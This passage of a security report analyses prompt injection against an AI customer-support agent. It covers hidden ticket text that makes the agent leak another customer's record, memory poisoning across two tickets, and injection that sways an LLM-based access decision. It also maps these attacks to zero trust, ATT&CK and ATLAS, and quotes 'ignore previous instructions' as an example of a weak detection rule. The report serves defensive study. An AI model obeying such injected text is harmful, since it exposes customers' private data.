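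*Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, a critical review, calls the guide's security advice competent but objects that it names no authors or sources. It also finds that the guide omits the Jericho Forum and Kindervag when tracing zero trust from a 1994 doctoral thesis to NIST's 2020 publication, and gives all US federal agencies a single 2027 deadline that never existed. These errors don't make the controls wrong, but without citations readers cannot tell which controls anyone has tested.

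The review does praise one idea in the guide, which is to ask whether a control makes an attack impossible or merely tedious. An automated attacker can repeat a tedious step thousands of times. The review reasonably qualifies this by noting that attackers have limited budgets and pay for the models they use.

*Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents* makes the more fundamental criticism that even when an agent has a verified identity, runs in a sandbox and uses only approved tools, something still has to decide whether a particular action belongs to the current task. This is slightly too broad, because the guide's top tier does call for a new decision at every action. But repeating the decision does not help if it is based on the same information each time. Anthropic acknowledges in the announcement that traditional access controls won't stop agents from misusing legitimate permissions.

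NIST has published questions on this subject but no design yet. In a concept paper open for comment from February to April 2026, Booth and colleagues ask how zero trust applies to agents and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection. The proposed project covers agents inside organisations but not external agents from untrusted sources. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports over 600 formal responses and a planned project to demonstrate identification, authentication and authorisation for agents.

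NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) organises 152 activities from the US defence department's zero trust strategy into five phases. The agency has published guidelines for the first three, which contain 14, 36 and 41 activities. The guidelines apply to "non-person entities" as well as people, so they would cover an agent, but none of the 91 activity titles mentions AI agents. An organisation that followed them would refuse access by default, divide its network into small segments, label its data and learn what normal behaviour looks like. The shop would need much of this groundwork before it could enforce any policy on its agent.

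### Why a hijacked agent passes

Suppose Ben's ticket contains hidden text telling the agent to read another customer's record, Anna's, and email it to him. The agent has its own identity, a fresh token and an enforcement point in front of its tools. The reason it can still leak the record follows from three premises:

1. The policy checks who is asking, for what, and in what context.
2. A hijacked agent has the right identity, and its permissions cover the request.
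3. The malicious instruction arrived as content, which the policy does not examine.

The decision point therefore allows the request.

The first premise follows from the inputs to the trust algorithm. In SP 800-207, "context" includes past behaviour, so an agent that behaves very strangely may be refused access. But Ben's attack needs only one lookup and one email, the same as an ordinary ticket.

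The part of the second premise about identity is hard to dispute, because the injection changes what the model proposes but not the program, its credential or its server. Valenzuela observes that a compromised agent can pass every identity check. Whether the part about permissions holds depends on how the shop sets them. It holds for the basic support agent, which is allowed to read any record and email any customer.

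The third premise depends on where the check happens. The ticket enters the agent program through flow 2, but the enforcement point is on flow 7. By then the request contains only a tool name and Anna's customer number, and nothing in it shows that Ben's ticket prompted the call. The shop could add a filter that examines tickets before the model reads them. Valenzuela includes one as a first layer of defence, but advises assuming that attackers will get past it.

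This is the confused deputy problem. Ben has no right to Anna's record and could not get it from the tool server himself. The agent has that right, but it would have no reason to request the record if Ben had not prompted it to. The policy checks only whether the agent has the right, so it allows the request.

Zero trust is still useful for agents because it limits a hijacked agent to its permissions. An agent with no access to payroll cannot leak payroll data, whatever instructions it reads in a ticket. Zero trust also denies access to a thief with an expired token. But it does little to control how a hijacked agent uses the permissions it has.

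Defenders can narrow permissions and check requests against the task, which makes the second premise false for more requests. They can also label data to address the third premise. Attestation and human approval add a check that the basic architecture lacks.

### Narrower permissions for each task

The shop could replace the agent's access to all records with a separate credential for each ticket. The credential for Ben's ticket would give access only to Ben's record and allow email only to Ben's address on file. The request for Anna's record would fail at the enforcement point, even if the hidden text had full control of the model. This defence doesn't depend on detecting the attack, so a better-worded ticket would not defeat it.

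It works only if ordinary code determines whose ticket it is, for example from the customer's login. If the model does this instead, the hidden text can lead it to treat the ticket as Anna's. Emailed tickets are riskier than tickets from logged-in customers because a sender's address can be forged.

This limit makes the agent less flexible. Someone may ask about a gift that another customer ordered, or may no longer have access to the email address on file. The shop has to write rules for such cases or pass them to staff. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* recommends granting the narrowest capability that still completes the task, but Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can do this when an agent's actions are hard to predict. Choosing that capability is fairly easy for a support agent, since most tickets concern one customer, but it would be much harder for a research assistant that has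 to search widely.

An agent with narrow permissions can also do harm within a single ticket. It could promise Ben a refund he isn't due, or send his record to an attacker who has taken over his account. *Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents* cites the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. The support agent needs all three to do its job, but the shop can reduce the amount of private data involved.

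### Checks against the stated task

A policy can also check whether an action belongs to the agent's job. Valenzuela suggests listing the permitted actions when an organisation first deploys an agent, and blocking everything else. If an agent's job is to read documents and draft replies, the policy would block an attempt to send passwords to a web address, whatever instructions the agent had received. The check takes little computation and does not depend on a model. But emailing customers is on the support agent's list, so the check would not stop the leak to Ben.

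*Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents* proposes that a service outside the agent issue a grant for each operation, stating the user, task, action, parameter limits and expiry time. A separate program would carry out the operation only if the grant covers it. For example, a grant could permit reading a single service's incident logs for the last 24 hours, excluding customer data. The essay reports no test of the design.

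It is hard to decide what the task is. The policy checks the support agent's actions against the task described in the customer's message, and an attacker can write that message. Asking the model to state its purpose does not solve this, because a hijacked model can produce an innocent-sounding answer. Booth and colleagues ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, but a policy should not treat an agent's stated intent as evidence that an action is legitimate.

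The shop could instead have customers choose from a menu, with options such as a late parcel, a return or a copy of an invoice, before the model reads any free text. Ordinary code could then allow only the steps needed for the chosen task. A customer could still choose the wrong option, but none would permit reading someone else's record. However, this would make the agent more like a conventional program, and people with unusual problems would have to wait for an employee.

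### Labels that track where data came from

Booth and colleagues propose that the system track the provenance of prompts and data, meaning where each piece came from, and use it in policy decisions. This would supply the information missing from the tool call. The agent program would mark Ben's ticket as outside text, and anything the model produced after reading it would carry the same mark. The policy could then refuse sensitive actions that carry the mark.

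This simple version is too crude for the support agent because every ticket is outside text, so every tool call would carry the mark. Refusing all marked calls would stop the agent from working, and allowing them all would make the mark useless.

More detailed labels could track where each value came from. When the agent tries to send an email, the policy could accept a recipient address from Ben's customer record but require approval for one copied from the text of his ticket. It could also refuse to put data from Anna's record into a message to Ben. This would stop a harmful combination of permitted steps, which per-ticket permissions might miss if staff had allowed an exception.

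Such labels are hard to maintain because a language model mixes its inputs. When it writes a sentence after reading a ticket, a help document and a customer record, nobody can reliably tell which of them determined a given word, so a cautious system must attach all three labels to the whole sentence. To keep labels precise, developers have to move values between tools with ordinary code and limit how much free text the model handles. They also have to store the labels with the data, so that a note the agent saves from Ben's ticket still counts as Ben's words next week.

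Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* describes a related design called CaMeL, in which the model proposes actions and a separate policy engine decides whether to carry them out. The engine follows fixed rules that injected text cannot override. Sophos considers the design particularly strong but reports that no mainstream agent program had adopted it. Most teams would therefore have to build new software to use it.

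### Attestation

Attestation usually means cryptographic proof that a computer is running the expected software. A hijacked agent would pass that test because the attack changes its input, not its code. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies attestation to the agent's behaviour. Its system, AEGIS, monitors agents on supercomputers, where many researchers share storage and an agent inherits all the permissions of the person who started it.

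Each agent gets a signed profile that limits which files, network addresses and tools it may use, how much data it may read or send, and whether it may share data with other agents. A monitor in the operating system records actions such as opening a file or making a network connection. Every second it sends a signed report to a central verifier, which compares the report with the profile. AEGIS can slow the agent down, cut off its access to shared files, suspend its job, or end the job and revoke its credentials, depending on how serious a violation is.

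The researchers tested four attacks on one machine, three times each. The attacks used poisoned data in shared storage, text planted by another user's job, a compromised tool, and several agents working together to smuggle data out. AEGIS detected all twelve attempts, with a median delay of about half a second for each attack. By the time of detection, between 50 and 519 bytes had left the machine.

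The delay depends mainly on how often the monitor reports, and it rose to five seconds when reports came every ten seconds. 519 bytes could contain a customer's name, address and card number, though it seems a tiny amount for a supercomputer that holds large datasets. AEGIS detects an attack after a violation has occurred, so it works better against slow thefts than against thefts that need only one message.

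Li, Niu and colleagues also ran simulated versions of the attacks. Three simpler defences, including a strict sandbox, each caught two of the four, and a system that analysed each agent's behaviour separately caught none. Removing any one of AEGIS's four specialised checks let one attack through. One of those checks, a search for known injection patterns, is off by default, so the standard configuration would have caught three of the four. Each check corresponds to an attack that the researchers built themselves, so the experiment cannot show how AEGIS would handle a different kind of attack.

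AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions. With so few actions, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 7% (at 95% confidence), even if they were a random sample of normal work. The verifier used only about 0.04% of processor time. Monitoring made file reads, the most affected operation, 28% slower in a stress test that did nothing but read files, so the effect on real work should be smaller.

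The AEGIS paper acknowledges that the system works only as well as its profiles, which is a serious limitation for the shop. The support agent would leak Anna's record in a short message, using an approved tool, a permitted database and the usual mail server. A profile would contain no rule against this unless it specified which customer each ticket concerned. With such a rule, the enforcement point could block the call before any data left.

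Valenzuela recommends a simpler way to detect a hijacked agent: planting fake records or credentials that no legitimate task would use. Any access to one triggers an alarm. This could reveal an agent copying the whole customer database, but probably not one that an attacker has told to fetch only Anna's record.

### Human approval

An employee could approve each email before the agent sends it. According to Pomerium, Anthropic's guide describes human approval as useful at every tier and essential for actions with serious consequences. An employee who notices Anna's address in a reply to Ben can stop an attack that no written rule covers.

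If the approval screen shows a summary written by the model, an attacker who hijacks the model can control what the employee reads before approving. The screen should instead show the exact message and recipient, without the sideways scrolling that hid stolen data in Huang and colleagues' test. Ordinary code should add the name of the customer whose record the agent read.

Approval also takes more than three hours of staff time a day if the agent sends 400 emails daily and each takes 30 seconds to check. People who approve hundreds of harmless messages are likely to start checking less carefully, even if no attacker is flooding them with requests. The shop could require approval only for unusual cases, such as a new recipient address, but then nobody would review a malicious email that the rules failed to flag.

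### A model as the decision point

Fixed rules cannot anticipate every legitimate request, so one alternative is to have a language model judge each one. *Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) builds a decision point from nine model-based agents. One acts as the policy engine and consults the other eight. Three core agents check identity, certificates and known threats, and any of them can refuse a request outright. If none does, five supporting agents assess factors such as recent activity and regulatory compliance.

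Each agent gives a trust score s and a confidence c, both between 0 and 1. The system combines them into a weighted average:

T = Σ(c × s) / Σc

The system allows the request if T reaches the threshold for the part of the network the requester wants to enter. Roy and colleagues report 95.0% accuracy, 93.9% precision and 96.3% recall. If a refusal counts as the positive result, the system allowed 3.7% of the requests it should have refused. If permission counts as the positive result, 6.1% of the requests it allowed should have been refused. Either rate would be high for an access system if an attacker can keep trying.

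The more basic problem is that a model acting as the decision point can be the target of prompt injection. The agents' prompts include details of the request and information such as login history, and some of that text may come from an attacker. For example, someone could type an instruction into the user name field of a login page, and the failed login would put it in the logs that one of the agents reads. Roy and colleagues say they restrict the agents' inputs to verified data, but a log entry can accurately record what an attacker typed and still contain an instruction.

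The formula does not support their argument that, because no single agent can grant access, a compromised agent can at worst cause a denial of service. The veto provides some protection, but one agent can still push the average over the threshold when no core agent refuses. Suppose the threshold is 0.65 and all eight agents give a trust score of 0.6 with a confidence of 0.5. The average is 0.6, so the system refuses the request. If an injection makes one supporting agent report 1 for both values, the average becomes (7 × 0.5 × 0.6 + 1) / (7 × 0.5 + 1), or about 0.69, and the system allows the request.

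One piece of injected text could also make several agents fail together, because they receive details of the same request. The policy engine is another weak point because it is also a model, and its job in the sample prompt is to choose which agents to consult, apply the formula and return the final decision.

Roy and colleagues set the models to choose the most likely next word every time, which makes their answers more consistent. Consistency helps with auditing, but it also means an injection that works once is likely to work again.

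It would be safer for ordinary code to decide from fixed rules and for the model only to add refusals. An attacker who took over the model with hidden text could then make it block legitimate requests or fail to stop a bad one that the rules permit, but could not gain access that the rules deny. The shop would still have to write those rules, including one for whose record a ticket may open.

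## How far do ATT&amp;CK and ATLAS describe attacks on agents?

A zero trust policy can enforce only the rules that someone has thought of. ATT&CK can help a team think of them because MITRE bases it on "real-world observations" of attackers (Harris, 2025, *MITRE Reveals “Detection Overhaul” In ATT&CK v18*). Defenders trust the catalogue because it relies on observed attacks, but this also made it slow to include attacks on agents.

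### How ATT&CK is built

MITRE arranges ATT&CK as a matrix. Each column is a tactic, such as Initial Access or Exfiltration, and each cell is a technique for achieving it. Many techniques have sub-techniques. Phishing, for example, is a technique for Initial Access, and one of its sub-techniques is sending a malicious attachment to a chosen person. MITRE keeps separate matrices for company systems (called Enterprise), mobile devices and industrial control systems. The support agent belongs under Enterprise.

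The columns roughly follow the order of an intrusion, but Rees, in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, warns against reading them as a timeline, because attackers skip columns and return to earlier ones. One technique can also serve several tactics. For example, Valid Accounts, in which an intruder uses genuine login details, appears under Initial Access, Persistence, Privilege Escalation and Stealth.

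The catalogue also covers the groups behind the intrusions, the software they use and their campaigns (sets of related intrusions). For defenders, it lists mitigations, which prevent a technique or make it harder to use. Its advice on detection has two levels, which SecurityWeek's *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (2025) describes. A detection strategy gives the general approach to spotting a technique, and analytics apply that approach to a particular platform, such as Windows. The analytics depend on data components, which are types of record, such as records of programs starting or files being opened.

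Suppose an intruder emails someone a document that starts a hidden program when opened. The detection strategy might be to look for office software that launches a command-line tool. A Windows analytic would then search the computer's process records for a word processor doing this. The method works because word processors seldom need to launch such tools. It would work less well for an agent, which legitimately uses its tools every time it answers a ticket.

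### What version 20 added

MITRE released version 20 of ATT&CK on 13 October 2026. *Updates* (2026) for that release lists 971 pieces of software, 182 groups and 61 campaigns across the three matrices. The table compares the Enterprise matrix in versions 19 and 20, using the figures in MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April.

| Enterprise matrix | Version 19 (April 2026) | Version 20 (October 2026) |
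|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 15 | 15 |
| Techniques | 222 | 227 |
| Sub-techniques | 475 | 479 |
| Mitigations | 44 | 44 |
| Detection strategies | 697 | 703 |
| Analytics | 1,758 | 1,770 |
| Data components | 106 | 106 |

Two of the new techniques, which Rees lists under Execution, are Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) and Direct Prompt Injection (T1699). According to a Japanese news report, *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), the release also covers the removal of data by AI agents. Many guides to agent security still include the outdated claim that ATT&CK has no techniques for attacks on language models.

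It was nearly true six months earlier. Version 19 had no technique for prompt injection, so teams had no identifier for it to put in a report or test against. It did mention the attack under another heading, as an example of something an attacker might conceal. The detailed record of version 19's changes, published by MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, includes an entry on hiding text with Unicode characters that most programs display as blank. Attackers can use these characters to put instructions for a model into an email that looks harmless to a person.

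The number of Enterprise mitigations did not change in version 20, and MITRE's release notes list no new ones. Existing mitigations still help, since the shop's best defence against a leak is to limit permissions, an idea much older than language models. But a team that looks up T1698 will find only general mitigations, none designed for prompt injection.

Some of the AI content in ATT&CK describes attackers using AI rather than attacks on agents. Version 20 includes a campaign in which intruders used AI to help breach Mexican government systems, and the matrix has a Reconnaissance technique called Query Public AI Services (T1682). A shop that searched the catalogue for "AI" would have to separate these entries from the ones that concern its own agent.

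### What the new techniques leave out

An attacker could exploit the support agent with two tickets. The first contains text that makes the agent save a false note that customers of a certain courier may receive copies of any order by email. A week later, the attacker requests a copy of Anna's order in a second, innocent-looking ticket. The agent reads its note, looks up Anna's record and sends it to the attacker.

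ATT&CK now has a technique for the text in the first ticket and apparently another for the email that takes the data out, but nothing specific for the note that connects them. The note is a form of persistence because it preserves the attacker's influence after the first ticket is closed. Rees lists 22 techniques under Persistence, including scheduled tasks, new user accounts and altered startup scripts, but none for an agent's memory. Version 20 added nothing to that column.

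None of the 13 techniques under Privilege Escalation matches the attack either. The closest is Valid Accounts, since the request to the tool server comes from a genuine account. But the attacker in this example never has the agent's credential and never logs in. A defender following the usual advice on stolen accounts would look for logins from strange places or at strange hours and find none. The agent is a confused deputy, and the matrix has no technique for that in any column up to and including Privilege Escalation.

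Other attacks on agents fit older techniques fairly well. A forged tool server is Supply Chain Compromise (T1195), as a forged software library would be. The same technique covers an honest-looking server that changes its tool descriptions after installation, as in the WhatsApp demonstration that NSA recounts. But a defender has to know that a description can do harm even when no code changes.

Rees lets readers filter the Enterprise matrix by 11 platforms, including Windows, Linux, containers and online software services, but none of them is an AI model or agent. This is a further gap because analytics are specific to a platform. A detection for the support agent has to be filed under whichever platform the agent program runs on, not under the model's input and tool calls, where the attack takes place.

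### How ATLAS differs

MITRE started ATLAS in 2020 and modelled it on ATT&CK. The July 2026 data file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), has 16 tactics. Of these, 14 link to the matching ATT&CK tactic. The exceptions are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging.

AI Model Access covers the kinds of access an attacker can have to a model, from knowing its internal workings to reaching it indirectly through a product that uses it. Any customer of the shop has indirect access, because the agent feeds their tickets to the model. In ordinary intrusions, attackers have to work to gain access, but here the shop provides it as part of the service.

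AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a substitute model or writing inputs that will mislead the real one. According to ATLAS, attackers can do some of this offline, which makes it hard to prevent. An attacker could build an imitation of the support agent, perhaps with the same commercial model, try hundreds of tickets on it, and send the shop only the best one. This makes low success rates in published tests less reassuring, since an attacker with a 15% chance per attempt can make the failed attempts on the imitation.

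The descriptions of many of the other tactics show that MITRE wrote them before agents were common. Persistence covers poisoned training data and manipulated models, but not memory. Defense Evasion is about avoiding AI-based security software, such as malware detectors. Execution is about running malicious code, but a ticket that gets the agent to send an email runs no code in the usual sense. Of the 16 descriptions, only the one for Lateral Movement, which MITRE added in October 2025, mentions AI agents. It describes them as valuable targets because they often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

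### Maturity grades and platform labels

ATT&CK leaves out attacks that nobody has seen in use. ATLAS includes them and gives each technique a maturity grade, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines:

- **Feasible** means that researchers have shown the technique to work in an academic setting.
- **Demonstrated** means that a red team (specialists who attack a system to test it) or a similar exercise has used it successfully on a realistic AI system.
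- **Realized** means that an attacker has used it in a real incident.

The ATLAS grades measure how well documented an attack is, not how difficult it is. ATLAS grades searching academic journals for information about a target's AI as only Feasible, but searching preprint sites as Demonstrated, although both are easy and involve much the same work. A Feasible grade therefore doesn't mean that a technique is too hard for a team's attackers.

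A technique and its sub-techniques can also have different grades, so the shop should check the grade of the exact entry it is using. For example, acquiring public AI artifacts is graded Realized, while its sub-technique for acquiring datasets is graded Demonstrated.

ATLAS also labels its entries by platform, including Predictive AI, Generative AI and Agentic AI, so a team can filter for Agentic AI. But that filter would hide some relevant entries. For example, the entry for searching technical databases for details of a company's AI is labelled only Enterprise, though the technique could help an attacker find out which model the shop uses.

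### The agent techniques in ATLAS

In autumn 2025 MITRE added a group of techniques specific to agents. Zenity, a company that sells security for agents, worked with MITRE on them and counts 14 techniques and sub-techniques in this first set. Some cover what an attacker might learn about an agent: what knowledge it has, which tools it can call and which events trigger it. The shop's agent is triggered by every new ticket.

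The table shows four techniques that matter most to the support agent, with the nearest ATT&CK entry for each.

| ATLAS technique | What it could mean for the shop | Nearest entry in ATT&CK version 20 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080) | A ticket leaves a false refund rule in the agent's memory | None under Persistence |
| Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081) | An intruder rewrites the standing instructions or adds a tool | None under Persistence that is specific to agents |
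| AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | A ticket makes the agent look up Anna's record | Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698), for the ticket that prompts the lookup |
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | The agent emails Anna's record to Ben | The removal of data by AI agents, as reported by 三村 |

ATLAS can describe every step of the two-ticket attack. The injected text is indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001), the false note is context poisoning, the lookup is tool invocation and the email is exfiltration through a tool. This gives the shop four places to test and four names to use when discussing the attack with a supplier.

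The names are less useful for deciding what to block, because "tool invocation" also describes an agent's normal work, including every legitimate lookup. It becomes an attack only when the wrong person has prompted it. Until autumn 2025 MITRE called this technique LLM Plugin Compromise, which suggested that something was wrong with the tool. The new name is more accurate, because both of the support agent's tools would work correctly during the attack.

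### How the links go out of date

On 28 April 2026, MITRE split the Enterprise tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth, which covers ways of going unnoticed, and Defense Impairment, which covers ways of damaging defences. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) reports that Stealth kept the old identifier, TA0005, while Defense Impairment received a new one, TA0112.

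The July ATLAS file still has a single tactic called Defense Evasion, which links to TA0005. The file's last modification date is 27 May, so MITRE edited it at least once after the split. The error is hard to notice because the link still works. It opens the page for Stealth, where nothing indicates that half of the old tactic has moved.

ATLAS links to 14 ATT&CK tactics, but the Enterprise matrix now has 15. The one without a counterpart is Defense Impairment, under which Rees lists 18 techniques. If the shop used the links to build a list of what to test, the list would include a ticket that makes the agent delete its own notes to hide an attack. But it could miss a ticket that makes an agent with wider permissions switch off logging.

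The links between individual techniques are uneven too. ATLAS links its technique for searching technical databases, and two of that technique's sub-techniques (preprints and technical blogs), to the ATT&CK technique T1596. The sub-technique on journals has no link, and nothing in the descriptions explains the difference. A missing link can therefore mean either that ATT&CK has no counterpart or that nobody filled in the field.

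Version 20 created new matches that the July file could not include. ATLAS treats direct and indirect prompt injection as sub-techniques of LLM Prompt Injection, while ATT&CK lists each as a separate technique. ATLAS also has a third kind, triggered injection, which has no separate entry among the ATT&CK Execution techniques. A team that keeps its own table of matches should record the version of each catalogue in every row and check the table after each release.

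### A threat model built on ATLAS

OpenClaw is a personal agent that people can run themselves and talk to through messaging services. Its developers publish a threat model arranged by ATLAS tactic. Under *Execution (AML.TA0005)*, each threat is listed with its ATLAS identifier, attack vector, affected components, current mitigations, residual risk and recommendations.

For direct prompt injection, the attack vector is a channel message that contains hostile instructions, and the affected components are the model and every surface that takes input. This is accurate, but a single ATLAS technique can be so broad that a developer still doesn't know which input to fix first. ATLAS gave OpenClaw's developers a checklist and a shared vocabulary, but they had to analyse the system using their own knowledge of it, including writing a separate description of trust boundaries and data flows.

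In their entry, OpenClaw's developers classify a hostile message in a channel as direct injection. By that reasoning, Ben's ticket to the support agent might also be direct, since he writes it knowing that the agent will answer. It is indirect if the ticket counts as content that the agent reads while working for the shop. The defences are much the same either way, but two companies could report identical attacks under different identifiers, which would distort any comparison of how common the two kinds are.

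One project found ATLAS usable, which is modest evidence that it fits attacks on agents. This shows that developers can sort known threats under its headings, but not how many threats they would have missed without ATLAS or how many they missed anyway.

### Prompt injection as a chain of stages

Bruce Schneier and colleagues use the term "promptware" for prompt injections that work in several stages, like a malware campaign. *Prompt injection is not the new SQL injection* (Heaton, 2026) summarises their seven stages. The matches to ATLAS tactics in the table are approximate.

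| Promptware stage | What happens | Closest ATLAS tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The injected text reaches the model | Initial Access or Execution |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets past the model's safety training | Privilege Escalation |
| Reconnaissance | The attacker learns what tools and services the agent can use | Discovery |
| Persistence | The text stays in memory or a database | Persistence |
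| Command and control | The agent fetches new instructions from the internet | Command and Control |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other users or systems | Lateral Movement |
| Action on objective | The attacker steals data, commits fraud or runs code | Exfiltration or Impact |

ATLAS has a place for every stage, so its tactics are broad enough to describe attacks on agents. The kill chain treats prompt injection as the way the attacker gets in, whereas ATT&CK and OpenClaw's threat model put it under Execution, the stage at which the attacker makes something run. The kill chain seems more accurate for the support agent, because the text gets in and takes effect at the same moment, when the model reads it.

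Privilege escalation also has different meanings. In the kill chain, it means getting the model to do something harmful that it would normally refuse to do, whereas in ATLAS it means gaining more permissions on a system. The support agent already has permission to read every record, so an attacker who wants Anna's record may not need to escalate in the ATLAS sense.

Heaton cites two demonstrations. In one, researchers used the title of a calendar invitation to make a victim's device secretly stream video. In the other, an email worm copied itself from inbox to inbox and stole data. The invitation attack clearly achieved initial access and an action on an objective, while the worm also moved laterally. Both attacks have more than one stage, which supports the comparison with malware. However, researchers built them, so they show what is possible rather than what criminals usually do.

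Heaton concludes that defenders should assume the attacker will get in, and should break the chain at a later stage. This is good advice for worms and attacks that depend on memory. It is less helpful for the simplest attack on the shop, in which Ben's ticket makes the agent look up Anna's record and email it to him. That attack needs no persistence, outside commands or spread to other systems, and it needs no reconnaissance if Ben can guess what a support agent does. The chain has only a beginning and an end, so the shop has to stop the harmful action itself.

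### Attackers who use AI

Anthropic has used ATT&CK to study a different problem, attackers' misuse of its Claude models. It analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that these accounts had used AI for all 14 tactics in the version of ATT&CK it used, from reconnaissance to impact, and for 482 unique sub-techniques.

The second figure, 482, is puzzling because version 20 has only 479 Enterprise sub-techniques and version 19 had 475. It probably includes techniques without sub-techniques, or entries from the other matrices. The number of tactics is easier to explain, because Enterprise had 14 before the April split. Anyone repeating the study today would have to decide, technique by technique, which old Defense Evasion cases belong under Stealth and which under Defense Impairment.

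The study shows that ATT&CK can be used to describe what attackers do with AI, but it doesn't show how much of their behaviour ATT&CK misses. Anthropic banned other accounts too, and chose these 832 because it had enough detail to map their activities to ATT&CK. Activities that were hard to map would have been less likely to enter the sample.

*Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, supports the catalogue more directly on this point. CISA has responded to numerous incidents in which intruders used teams of AI agents to automate parts of an attack. It concludes that the agents made intrusions faster and more widespread but did not change the intruders' techniques or the weaknesses they targeted. If so, a company that already uses ATT&CK to defend its network against people can keep using it against AI agents, though it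 will have less time to react.

None of this applies to the support agent. An AI that breaks into a Windows server leaves the same traces as a person would, because the target is the same. When the target is an agent, the attacker writes something persuasive, which the older techniques barely cover.

### The lag between research and the catalogue

*Not What You've Signed Up For* described indirect prompt injection almost three years before ATT&CK listed it in version 20. The institute that hosts the paper dates it to November 2023.

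MITRE is deliberately slow to add attacks to ATT&CK. The catalogue is useful because each entry describes something an organisation may really face, which would no longer be true if MITRE accepted every attack that worked in a laboratory. Prompt injection was hard to judge by this standard because the danger was obvious but the incidents were few. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that it still tops the list of risks to language model applications kept by OWASP, a software security non-profit.

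The small number of incidents could mean that attackers have easier ways to make money, or that companies don't notice when an agent has been hijacked. The second possibility would be a serious problem for any catalogue based on observation, since undetected attacks never enter it. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Palo Alto Networks' threat research team Unit 42, reports indirect prompt injections on the web, so at least some attackers are trying. This finding fits either explanation, because anyone who looks can find injections on web pages, but their effects appear only in the logs of the agents that read them.

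### Few traces in the logs

Even with a complete catalogue, the shop would still have to detect attacks. Most of the data components that MITRE revised for version 20 concern programs, files, commands, logins and network traffic, but a hijacked support agent starts no new program and opens no unusual network connection. The most promising component is Application Log Content, which covers whatever an application records about its own work, so what the shop can detect depends on what its developers chose to log.

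Suppose the log contains only the name of each tool, the record it read and the address it emailed. An ordinary ticket from Ben and a malicious one might look like this:

| Event | Ordinary ticket | Malicious ticket |
|---|---|---|
| First tool call | Read record 2041 | Read record 3377 |
| Second tool call | Email ben@example.com | Email ben@example.com |

The right-hand column looks suspicious only to a reader who knows that record 3377 is Anna's and that the ticket came from Ben. If the agent program also logs which customer sent each ticket, ordinary code can compare that customer with the record's owner and raise an alarm if they differ.

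The alarm will sometimes go off for legitimate tickets. If the agent handles 400 tickets a day and 2% involve another customer's record for a good reason, such as a gift, there will be 8 false alarms a day, or 240 in 30 days. If there is one real attack in that time, only one alarm in 241 is genuine. The alarm also misses attacks within a single customer's record, because an email promising an undeserved refund looks the same in the log as an honest one.

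Text does leave one kind of trace: the ticket stays in the ticket store, so the shop can read it after a complaint, unlike malware that deletes itself. A short program can also find some injections by searching tickets for the invisible Unicode characters described in version 19, which honest customers have little reason to type. This check misses injections written in plain, polite English.

D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, links attacks to defences through the digital objects that both involve, such as files or accounts. The entry for indirect prompt injection, MITRE's *Indirect*, has no such objects yet, so D3FEND cannot link it to a defence.

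Teams often summarise their detections as coverage, the share of techniques for which they have at least one rule. This figure can mislead even for conventional attacks. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* describe a study of 144 detection rules for Windows, which found that a list of matched techniques does not show how deep or how good the detection is. For the support agent, a single rule that looks for the words "ignore previous instructions" would count as coverage of T1698, but it would miss almost any attacker who put a little thought into avoiding it.

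### MITRE's answer to the lag

MITRE has responded mainly through ATLAS. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) reports that its Secure AI project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, a maturity filter and a way to respond rapidly to new threats. Techniques graded Feasible let a team prepare for an attack before anyone has suffered it. The shop can filter for Realized techniques if it wants a short list of proven dangers, or look at all three grades if it is designing a new agent.

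This deals with the lag reasonably well. ATLAS had agent techniques a year before ATT&CK version 20 appeared, and the shop can use both catalogues. The combined list is longer, though, with weaker evidence behind some of it, and someone has to decide which of the Feasible attacks deserve time and money.

Adding entries does not make an attack easier to see in a log, but the Secure AI project also includes work on testing. Its team wrote scripts that imitate prompt injection against a company's chatbot and let the user choose which model to attack. The team plans to release the scripts publicly and connect them to Caldera, MITRE's tool for simulating attacks. The shop could adapt such a script to send its agent a hundred malicious tickets and count how often Anna's record leaks, then change a permission or a filter and run the same tickets again.

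## How are the three frameworks joined into one model?

Suppose one of those test tickets works, and the agent emails Anna's record to Ben. In STRIDE, this is a loss of confidentiality. In ATLAS, it is an indirect prompt injection followed by exfiltration. In zero trust, it is a call that the enforcement point should have refused.

The three descriptions fit into one model because each supplies something the others lack. A STRIDE threat has a place in the diagram but is too general to test, so it is paired with an ATLAS technique, which is specific enough to test but isn't tied to any part of the shop's system. A policy rule can then block the attack, but only once someone has worked out what to block. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* similarly assigns what could go wrong to threat modelling, and how an organisation keeps control of its agents to zero trust governance.

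### Why there is no simple lookup table

It would be convenient to look up a STRIDE category and find the matching technique and control. Two cases show why this doesn't work.

One technique can violate several properties. For example, an attacker using Valid Accounts (T1078) might log in to the shop's systems with a stolen employee password. The attacker then poses as the employee (spoofing), gains the employee's rights (elevation of privilege) and leaves log entries under the employee's name (repudiation). *ISADM* (Hasan, Shajeeb and colleagues, 2025), a method for banks, lists the technique under all three categories.

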